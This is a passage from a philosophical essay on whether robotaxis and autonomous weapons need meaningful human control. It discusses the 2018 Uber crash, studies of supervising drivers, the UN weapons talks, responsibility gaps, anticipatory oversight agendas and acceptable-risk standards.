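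If that is right, control without an operator is easy to achieve, but it belongs to whoever sets the parameters. An empty robotaxi would extend the will of the company that runs it. Anyone who argues that *society* controls the car needs the tracking condition that Wood rejects, and so cannot simply adopt his answer to Asaro.

The argument from judgement applies to driving at least as well as to weapons. Legislators who forbid crossing a solid line rely on drivers to notice the rare cases where following the rule defeats its purpose. But a mistaken refusal to cross usually delays the trip by a few minutes, which is far less serious than the deaths caused by a mistaken attack. For cars, the argument supports letting people overrule the software when it is stuck, but it gives much weaker support for having a human supervise the whole trip.

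### Stopping an error that nobody foresaw

The fail-safe argument seems to apply to cars unchanged. No developer can anticipate everything, and a person watching the road with their own eyes won't make the same mistakes as the software. Unlike the other arguments, this one can be tested experimentally, because it implies that a human who is present will step in.

Aviation gives reason to doubt this view for the fastest decisions. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that swerve away from other aircraft, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the default policy in split-second emergencies is for pilots to defer to the system. Pilots can override it, for example when the other pilot has obviously done so, but nobody expects them to do better than the system in general.

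The best-known failure of a human fail-safe on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. It was the first time a self-driving test vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving.

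A safety operator sat behind the wheel to handle this kind of event. She was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber because it had not adequately guarded against the complacency that sets in when people watch automation that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one the previous autumn. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

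Attentive supervisors can fail in the same way as the distracted employee. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. They had seen it but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

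*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* looks more closely at how a driver and automation share the steering. The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a rural two-way road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic, while the participants controlled only the steering. Each person drove once manually and then eight times with automation. In every automated drive, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing.

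Four of the eight drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously. The other four used traded control, in which the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough, then gives way completely and takes over again about a second after the driver lets go. Drivers reacted to the failure much faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also kept a longer margin before a collision, by 0.35 standard deviations.

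Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, and that a bigger correction feels more like being in charge. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits poorly with the comparison between the two modes, in which shared control produced both the faster reactions and the higher ratings.

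Drivers' sense that the car understood them was just as unreliable. They rated its understanding higher when the wheel resisted them less, even though the automation followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to any driver. A supervisor's report of being in control is therefore poor evidence that they are in control.

The sample was small, and all the participants were students or researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36. The authors treat the results as preliminary. The drivers probably did better than they would in ordinary driving, because they knew the automation might fail, it failed in every automated drive, and each drive lasted less than two minutes. Uber's operator had the harder task of staying alert through a long and mostly uneventful shift.

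The mode that kept people's hands busy produced the better result. A fully autonomous car can't use that mode, because a person who continuously steers along with the software is driving. Supervising a driverless car is closer to traded control, in which a person does nothing for long stretches and then suddenly has to act. As the software improves, those stretches get longer and the supervisor gets less practice.

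Supporters of human presence can answer that poor supervision calls for better supervision. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman would give the operator clearer grounds for doubt and real authority to act, and some tasks leave time to use both. A person can usefully spend ten minutes reviewing a proposed target, or one minute reviewing a blocked lane. But a sudden hazard in traffic leaves only a second or two, and the evidence suggests that a present human is an unreliable fail-safe in such cases. The argument for presence therefore supports much less than its defenders need, even for cars, where it seemed to fit best.

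### The right to a human decision

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that no machine should control whether a human being lives or dies, even one that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. The Holy See has taken this position. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Spoljaric and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing. Asaro connects this view to the rights to life and due process, arguing that nobody may take a life unless a human being has considered whether taking it is justified.

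Wood denies that autonomous weapons decide anything. They execute processes, and the people who set the targeting parameters have already decided what those processes will lead to. This fairly corrects talk of machines choosing who dies, but it does not fully answer Asaro's point, because the people who set the parameters decided about a class of targets and never considered the individual person who fell into it.

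That is also true of older weapons. Long-range artillery and mines kill people whom nobody considered individually. Wood uses the example of an anti-tank mine, planted with proper precautions, to argue that distance alone does not make a weapon wrong. Asaro's side would have to explain why selection by software is worse than a mine that explodes no matter who sets it off, or else condemn many existing weapons too.

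This argument hardly applies to robotaxis, whatever its merits in war. It concerns whether the death of a person targeted by a weapon has been given the consideration it demands, and a robotaxi doesn't target anyone. Pedestrians have a claim to careful driving, but a human decision to run them over would be no better than a machine's. The closest parallel is software that shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians. Those pedestrians have a complaint about how the company balanced the risks, but putting a supervisor in the car wouldn't resolve it.

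### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

If control requires a human decision in every attack, no weapon that picks its own targets can be under control, so a rule that permits only controlled weapons would ban all such weapons. Wood calls conceptions of control like this "bans in disguise".

Wood quotes Human Rights Watch's statement that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful control. His complaint that the principle leads to a ban is therefore no objection to people who want one. It has more force against those who offer meaningful human control as guidance for building and using autonomous systems responsibly, since on the strict reading the guidance would have nothing to apply to.

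A better objection is that requiring a human to be present forbids too much. Anti-missile systems and vehicles' active protection systems often run without a human in or over the loop because threats arrive too fast. Some defensive cyber tools work only if they act independently. Even a weapon with no autonomy can scatter its payload over an area, and if each strike counts as an attack, no human decides on each attack. Wood adds that "attack" in international law can mean a larger concerted effort, so a human decision about an attack may cover many strikes.

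Defenders of human presence can allow exceptions. Both the ICRC's emphasis on weapons that target people and Amoroso and Tamburrini's variable standard leave room for a system that shoots down missiles. But an exception for speed is hard to reconcile with the fail-safe argument, because it removes the human in the cases where an unforeseen error would do damage fastest.

The same logic applies to cars, where the problem is easier to see. A fully autonomous car has no operator by definition, so the principle that control needs an operator rules out control of the car however it behaves. The principle therefore needs independent support. Of the four arguments, those about weighing particular cases and exercising judgement give it some, but mainly when the car can stop and ask a human. A legislature might still require a human supervisor, as some have, but it would need a reason other than the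 supervisor's supposed ability to catch sudden errors.

### Where the UN weapons talks stand

Diplomats have not settled whether weapons need a human present. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

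The group moved away from the campaigners' term "meaningful human control". Wood notes that the group's 2025 draft instead used "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states had come to see the earlier term as too political. Under the draft, a weapon's effects should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Commanders could in principle meet that standard from a distance.

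The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that the text no longer included wording on human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not reflect all the progress made but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

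Those negotiations did not begin. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding agreement at a review conference in Geneva that November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

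The final wording came out of a session that ran into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026) describes it from the side of the treaty's supporters in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

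The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, but states have put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

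The 98 states counted support a binding treaty, but a state can want one without accepting that a human must decide on each attack. Even a treaty with strong language on human control could place that control in planning, as Roorda does, or require supervision, as the ICRC does. States have not yet agreed on a treaty that specifically requires any of these for autonomous weapons.

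## The view that someone must answer for the system, though nobody need be present

People who don't think a human must be present can still insist that someone be responsible for the system. On this view, an empty robotaxi may drive with nobody watching, provided that at least one identifiable person understands what it can do and must answer for what it does. A car that reliably served legislators, pedestrians and passengers would still be outside human control if its conduct could not be traced back to anyone.

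Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, tracing, commits them to this view. Their theory supports the substitution claim because it lets a system track the reasons of people far from the road, but it limits the claim because it requires at least one of those people to answer for the result.

### Acting on somebody else's reasons

The two philosophers explain the condition by comparing machines with people. A system that fails to track reasons resembles someone in the grip of a phobia or a powerful drug, while one that tracks reasons but can't be traced back to anyone resembles a victim of brainwashing or manipulation. For example, a cult member running errands for the leader might find another route when a road is closed and drop an errand when it no longer serves the leader's interests. His conduct responds very well to reasons, but the reasons are the leader's.

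If none of the people who act through a machine both understands and endorses how it decides, they are in the same position as the cult member, because things happen through them for reasons that are not their own.

The comparison is less effective against the idea that society controls the car. A brainwashed person usually has a manipulator, and most people would say that the manipulator is in control. Perhaps the public controls the car in the same way. But unlike a cult leader, who knows what his follower will do and that others could blame him for it, a public that wrote its traffic laws before the car existed knows neither. Tracing requires this knowledge, so the comparison illustrates the condition more than it proves it.

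### Back to the decision to drink

Under tracing, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, but tracing can also clear a driver. If somebody had tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead.

In earlier work, van den Hoven applied this idea to pilots who rely on automated systems. Before they fly, pilots must check, or have others check, whether those systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of the omission. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers therefore have a duty to give pilots a system that pilots can check.

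The pilot's closest counterpart in a robotaxi company is the manager who releases new software to the fleet. Before the release, that manager can ask how the car treats cyclists, or what it does when it loses its connection to remote staff. A later crash may result from the manager's failure to ask.

Neither the manager nor the drunk driver can foresee a particular crash; the driver doesn't know which pedestrian will be in the road. An important difference is that drinking before driving is wrong, whereas releasing a carefully tested car is not. Where the earlier choice was reasonable, tracing identifies the person who made it but no wrongdoing. Defenders of this view then have to explain what that person is responsible for.

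### Knowledge in one office, responsibility in another

Tracing can also fail when many people are involved. For example, military programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for it to poorly trained commanders who overestimate its abilities.

The same thing could happen with a robotaxi. Suppose an engineer at the developer knows that the software sometimes mistakes a van waiting in a queue for a parked one. The engineer records the fault and assumes that the fleet company will avoid streets where the fault matters. The fleet company's manager accepts that people will hold him responsible for the cars, but he has only seen them on easy routes and thinks they handle vans well. An official at the regulator approved the service based on the company's documents. She understands the software less well than either of them and considers individual manoeuvres the company's responsibility.

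A car then pulls out around a queueing van and hits a motorcyclist. Nobody had both the engineer's knowledge and the manager's sense of responsibility. This would be true even if the car had followed traffic law on every previous trip. Merging the two companies would not necessarily help, because the same split can occur between two departments.

This verdict is less secure than it looks, because the definition of tracing requires only that a person be *in the position to* understand that others may hold them responsible. The engineer surely is, since anyone who writes driving software can work out that people will object if it injures someone. On this lenient reading there is no gap, and the military programmers would satisfy the condition too. The example shows a gap only if tracing requires people to actually recognize their responsibility. This stricter reading fits the purpose that Santoni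 de Sio and van den Hoven give the condition, which is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm.

A company might try to meet the stricter condition by naming one manager who answers for the fleet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, warns against doing this in name only. After an incident, organizations often blame whoever approved the action or happened to be on call. Responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. If it doesn't, the organization can give that person more authority, access, tools and time. The robotaxi manager would need to see the engineer's notes and be able to take cars off the road.

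Authority may also affect whether people feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The participants were much closer to events than a fleet manager would be, but the result suggests that a manager with a title and no power might soon fail the awareness part of tracing.

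### Four kinds of responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that blame requires knowledge and control, which people lose when a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned. In his view, society would then have to either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can be blamed for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that machines that don't learn can cause gaps too.

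| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Several people contribute to an avoidable crash, each with a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The engineers cannot tell a victim's family why the car pulled out |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Only the company's experts understand the car that an agency approved |
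| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | An engineer thinks the choice of streets is somebody else's job |

The engineer, the manager and the official have an active responsibility gap before the crash, which may become a culpability gap afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. They want tracing to prevent both impunity and scapegoating, which means blaming people who had no fair chance to avoid the harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the human nearest a system absorbs the blame for wider failures. In a robotaxi company, that human could easily be a remote assistant.

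The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how widely responsibility might be traced. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it was too simple to hold only the safety operator responsible. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible to attract technology companies. Both therefore seem to share some moral culpability and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation. However, Arizona is an awkward example for the substitution claim because the public reason for making the tests possible was economic.

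### An agenda written in advance

Someone who isn't watching a system can still oversee it by settling beforehand how it should act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved every action, the secretary would hardly save her any time. But if she reviewed only its overall results, she might notice a problem too late. Over a week, the secretary might turn down many meetings, each for a good reason, and most of them might be with students who need supervision, a pattern she would reject.

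Baum and colleagues call the person who delegates the task the principal. Before the system acts, the principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For a robotaxi, it might include:

- **purposes**, such as carrying passengers safely
- **limits on what the system may do**, such as a ban on crossing solid lines
- **considerations for cases the rules leave open**, such as courtesy to cyclists
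- **escalation conditions**, which determine when the system must hand a decision to a human, such as when a van has blocked the lane for a minute

The principal later inspects what the system did and revises the agenda. For example, each robotaxi may be right to wait behind a van, but the principal might find from the records that waiting robotaxis delay the same bus route every morning. The principal could then shorten the wait before a car asks for help.

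In mixed traffic this is more realistic than continuous supervision, because the principal has time to think. But Baum and colleagues intend the agenda to complement live intervention, and its escalation conditions work only if someone is available to respond.

The agenda must also represent reasons that can outweigh one another, which a closed list of rules would not do. People must be able to read the records, and revisions must take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current AI agents meet these standards and would postpone the use of any high-risk agent that cannot.

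### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must answer for harm the system causes, even if the agenda was good and the principal inspected the records carefully. They mean that others may demand the principal's reasons, and that blame is appropriate only if the principal can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Who pays compensation is a separate matter.

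This idea comes from Maximilian Kiener, one of the four, who argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents may still ask the driver to account for his part, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

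Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, they still have that reason and should do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing includes answering to the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

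David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that someone who could not foresee a harm had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the opportunity came earlier, when the person could take precautions. This reply fits driverless cars, because nearly all of people's chances to prevent a crash come before the journey.

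It also deals with the manager who released a well-tested car, who is answerable for the crash but not to blame for it. A sceptic could still say that the duty to reply is ordinary decency towards people one has hurt, not a form of responsibility. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a decisive proof.

### How the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure. Each could happen to the robotaxi behind the van:

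- **Specification:** The principal writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda. It might not cover a blocked lane next to a solid line.
- **Translation:** The system's design does not carry the agenda over properly. The principal permits crossing with a human's approval, but the software turns this into an absolute ban.
- **Compliance:** The system does not follow the agenda while it runs. The car crosses when it should have waited.
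- **Inspection:** Nobody properly compares the car's behaviour with the agenda, so nobody notices the delayed buses.

The principal is at fault for a careless specification or inspection. The provider, the company that built the system, answers for failures of translation and compliance, and for records that nobody could have read. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. The classification is useful because it ties each failure to somebody who could have done something about it. It would have separated the fleet manager's ignorance of the software fault from the fault itself.

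One objection concerns moral luck, the way events outside people's control affect how others judge them. A principal may write a careful agenda and still be unlucky in the cases that come up. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach moves this luck without removing it. They reply that the principal is answerable either way, and that luck affects only whether the answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault. This protects an unlucky principal from automatic blame. But people usually demand answers after someone has been hurt, so a careless principal whose cars happen to hit nobody may never have to give one.

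Another objection is that the paperwork might create an illusion of control, since a company could write an impressive agenda and hold regular inspections without changing how its cars drive. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal does not prevent this. They argue only that it makes the problem easier to detect, because others can compare the agenda and the records with the system's behaviour. For robotaxis, this reply depends on whether anyone outside the company can see the records and has the resources to challenge them.

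### Could a legislature be the principal?

If a legislature could be the principal, the middle position would come close to the substitution claim. Society's representatives would write the agenda as traffic law and answer for it. Legislators do write rules in advance, have a public duty to guard against road deaths, and can hold hearings and amend the law.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say it would need further work to cover institutions or several principals. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* allows "a responsible human or institution" to satisfy the tracing condition, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one individual human.

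Even if an institution can answer for a system, a legislature is poorly suited to do so. It permits robotaxis, but the company decides to send them out, so the company does the delegating. A legislature rarely looks at driving records and may take years to change a rule. Its members may have voted for the same law for different reasons, and some will have left office by the time a crash happens.

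Legislators write laws for people, which creates a further difficulty. Baum and colleagues point out that when people delegate to other people, they leave much of what they want unstated, because training, shared culture and conversation fill the gaps. For a machine, somebody has to make those expectations explicit. Legislators wrote traffic laws for human drivers who already know roughly what a solid line is for. Someone else therefore has to turn those laws into an agenda that a car can follow, making many choices the legislators never made.

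The principal is more plausibly someone at the fleet company, with the law as part of the agenda. Baum and colleagues already expect employers and regulators to constrain what a principal may write. A regulator could also be a candidate if a named official inspected the records, understood the cars and could suspend the service.

Under this arrangement, public values influence the system through someone whose job is to uphold them. Veluwenkamp worried that some moral reasons may apply to everyone, in which case tracking them would not show whose reasons a system tracks. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to the principal because of the principal's role. They accept that their account therefore covers only systems with such a principal, so it would not cover a car that tracked society's reasons without one.

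### The problem of many hands

Large organizations make it hard to find the one person that tracing requires. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it (quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The problem is older than AI. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that responsibility gaps with AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can itself be a responsible agent.

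Tracing requires people to face this problem but does not solve it. If no individual understands the robotaxi and recognizes their responsibility for it, the car is not under meaningful human control, however responsible the company is as a whole. The company then has to reorganize until somebody meets the condition. This demand is sensible, but as software grows more complex, one person may no longer be able to understand enough of it.

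Kiener thinks too many people are responsible, not too few. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all contribute to a fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle. Anyone who helped cause the harm and had an obligation to guard against it is answerable, even if nobody is to blame. He accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice. Under strict answerability, a victim's family can be surer of having people to question than of getting an explanation. They might receive five honest accounts of work done properly and still not learn why the car hit their relative.

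It can also be unclear who is responsible when no single person's contribution made a difference. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour the same amount of a substance into a lake. Any two of these doses would poison it. No one person could have saved the lake by holding back, so Fischer and Ravizza's test of control seems to imply that nobody is responsible. The same problem could arise with a robotaxi if three teams each slightly reduced a safety margin and any two of the reductions were enough to cause a crash.

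Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which requires only that a person's action would make a difference in at least one possible scenario. Each polluter meets this test, because each would make the difference if only one of the others had poured. This gives the right result for the lake and for the three teams. They admit that the test may be too weak, and in a company with thousands of employees it could make almost everyone responsible for almost everything.

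### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand also show that different kinds of responsibility require different amounts of control. Blaming people for an outcome requires believing that they had control over it, but a reasonable suspicion is enough to ask them to account for it. People responsible for a future outcome must be able to bring it about under normal circumstances, by monitoring a process and stepping in when necessary.

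Their example is the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passengers' safety without being on any of the vehicles. The director must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. Nobody expects the director to prevent every accident, and an unforeseeable storm or terrorist attack would not show that giving them this responsibility was wrong. The director of a robotaxi company could be responsible in the same way, except that checking the software would largely replace hiring and training drivers. The comparison is good support for the view that somebody can be responsible for a journey without supervising it.

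But van de Poel and Sand also argue that people can take responsibility for things they do not yet control. A resident worried about dangerous traffic might decide to make the neighbourhood safer, and then organize the neighbours or run for the city council to gain the power to do so. This is reasonable if the resident has good reason to think they can gain enough control. Kiener's *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* (2022) likewise considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do.

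If responsibility can come before control, finding someone who will answer for a car does not prove that anyone controls it. A chief executive could accept full responsibility for a fleet whose behaviour nobody at the company understood. Injured people would have someone to question, but the cars would drive as before. Tracing rules out this simple case because it also requires the responsible person to understand what the system can do. But someone could fully understand a car's faults and still lack the authority to correct them.

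Van de Poel and Sand would therefore expect the executive to acquire the missing control, since taking on a responsibility brings a duty to become able to fulfil it. They also doubt that others can impose moral responsibility on a person for something beyond that person's control. If a government made a manager responsible for a fleet the manager could not yet control, the manager would have a legal or political task, which would become a moral responsibility only once the manager voluntarily accepted it.

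## The view that acceptable risk is the right standard, not human control

If a robotaxi hardly ever hurts anyone, it may not matter whether anybody controls it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, take a first step toward this view by denying that responsibility gaps exist. When an autonomous machine does harm, they argue, either nobody deserves blame, or its designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the problem is instead that some machines impose more risk than is morally acceptable.

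The fear of responsibility gaps is one of the main reasons people give for wanting meaningful human control. If no such gaps exist, the demand for control needs another justification.

### Why there might be no gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can rightly blame any human for it. They think this definition contradicts itself:

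1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.

The second step is a principle that philosophers call "reason implies can", which holds that someone has a reason to do something only if they can do it. For example, nobody has a reason to jump over a house, however useful that might be.

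The argument is limited because it leaves open which half of the definition is false in a given case. A bereaved family might learn only that blame was never fitting, which was their complaint. The argument also depends on how a gap is defined. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can attribute and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. That definition isn't contradictory, since the theories or the intuitions could be wrong.

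Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do explain why the intuitions might be wrong. People move too quickly from harm to blame, forgetting that someone who caused harm may have a justification or an excuse. People also overlook indirect blame, such as the blame a person bears for tampering with a driver's brakes. The two philosophers call the people who design, build and regulate a machine its "enablers". A fully autonomous car has enablers but no operators, so if it crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame.

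People also compare machines with the wrong humans. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and early writer on autonomous weapons, pointed out that a soldier who did what such a weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that pursues goals but cannot grasp moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong when a young child escapes blame. This is fair, but if a four-year-old takes the car keys and crashes the family car, people hold the parents responsible, and a company that sends out cars for money is at least as responsible as those parents.

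The arguments so far concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "deflationism", their term for dismissing the responsibility gap as a false problem, and they also count missing explanations and neglected duties as gaps. Proof that someone can always be blamed would not close those other gaps.

### Control gaps and the duty to close them

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if the causal control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should "possess or emulate". Causal control is what the agent brings about. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them, which Fischer and Ravizza called guidance control. The definition includes "emulate" because a machine without moral understanding can still behave as if it responded to moral reasons.

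People can have control gaps too. A drunk driver has less moral control than he should have when he gets into the car, and he exposes everyone on his route to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes is not to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that her accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, however terrible the result. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi could kill someone even if it had no control gap.

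The two philosophers let the acceptable level of risk vary with the type of agent. People may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not the same flaws in a machine that could have been built without them. They therefore deny that a machine is acceptable just because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A fleet of self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers might still be unacceptable if its makers could easily have made it much safer.

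They say a machine must meet the level of risk "deemed to be morally acceptable" for its type, but not what that level is or who decides it. We can't set the level by asking who is to blame, because whether the sober driver was blameless already depends on how much care others may expect of her. A single number also can't capture risk, because it matters who bears it. Two fleets might kill equally many people each year, but if one killed mostly its own passengers and the other mostly cyclists, a city could reasonably accept only the first.

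Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that control gaps give rise to a duty to prevent or close them, which they call a duty of moral control. They describe it as second-order because it is an obligation to ensure that other obligations can be met. For example, someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning ought to set an alarm. Similarly, a company whose cars must not hit people ought to give the cars the means to avoid doing so. If a machine lacks moral agency, the duty falls on its enablers.

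Enablers can breach this duty even if no harm results. A careless company has done wrong even if its cars hit nobody, although someone still has to discover the breach. The duty also covers the case where software mistook a queueing van for a parked one. Tracing failed there because nobody had both the engineer's knowledge and the manager's sense of responsibility. If the fault made the car too dangerous, the car had a control gap before it reached the motorcyclist. The engineer should have pressed for a repair and the manager should have asked about vans, so both can be to blame even though neither met the tracing condition.

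### Control as one option among four

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap. The examples in the last column apply them to a robotaxi.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The machine becomes able to respond to moral reasons itself | The car grasps why it is wrong to cut off a cyclist |
| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the machine and can improve its decisions | A remote supervisor stops the car from passing the van |
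| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage | The software caps the car's speed near schools |
| Social control | Rules restrict the machine or the conditions in which it works | The city bars the fleet from its busiest cycling streets |

The first two methods increase the moral control the machine has or emulates. The others reduce the risk, so the machine needs less moral control.

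On this list, meaningful human control is mainly for machines that still have operators. Control by society, as defenders of the substitution claim describe it, would mostly count as social control, which is a separate entry, so part of the disagreement is about words. But the list also makes meaningful human control optional, which is a real difference. If unacceptable risk is the only thing wrong with a control gap, a car that reliably behaves as if it responded to the right reasons could be permissible without being under anyone's control. The substitution claim would then be unnecessary. A regulator could decide whether to allow the car by asking how dangerous it is, and to whom, without asking who controls it.

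Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not put the conclusion this bluntly, and a regulator may need more than a safety record to judge a car's risk. The car that treats white vans as walls may have an excellent record in a city where most vans are white, but that record would be misleading evidence of how it would behave where most vans are blue. To judge the risk in new conditions, someone has to know what the car responds to. The risk standard therefore requires some of the same testing as tracking and some of the same understanding as tracing, but only as much as safety requires. Given enough driving in the same conditions, a regulator could have good evidence that a car is safe without anyone understanding why.

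### Which human, and control over what

The phrase "meaningful human control" can refer to several demands, and low risk satisfies only some of them. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or it may describe the human, as it would if a hospital let only people who can read X-rays overrule its diagnostic software. The demand may also be for control over what is meaningful in life, such as what counts as beautiful or fair. The human could be a designer, an operator, a government or someone the system affects, and they could control its training data, the information it receives, what it does or where people may use it.

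The people a system affects are easy to forget. A cyclist at a junction often looks for the driver's eyes and sets off only when sure the driver has noticed them. With an empty robotaxi, the cyclist loses this small amount of control over their own safety. The car may have detected them and be extremely unlikely to hit them, but they don't know that. A light showing that the car had detected them might restore some of this control, but a better crash record would not.

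Distinguishing these demands also helps explain why Veluwenkamp (2025) revised the concept of responsibility gaps again. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* calls the current concept defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps, which are difficulties in identifying who is to blame, and control misalignments, which are faults in how control is distributed.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, to distinguish not knowing who is responsible from nobody being responsible. A crewman was asleep when he should have closed the doors, someone else failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to establish who was responsible for what. Better records and investigation,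 rather than an operator, are the remedy for this epistemic kind of gap.

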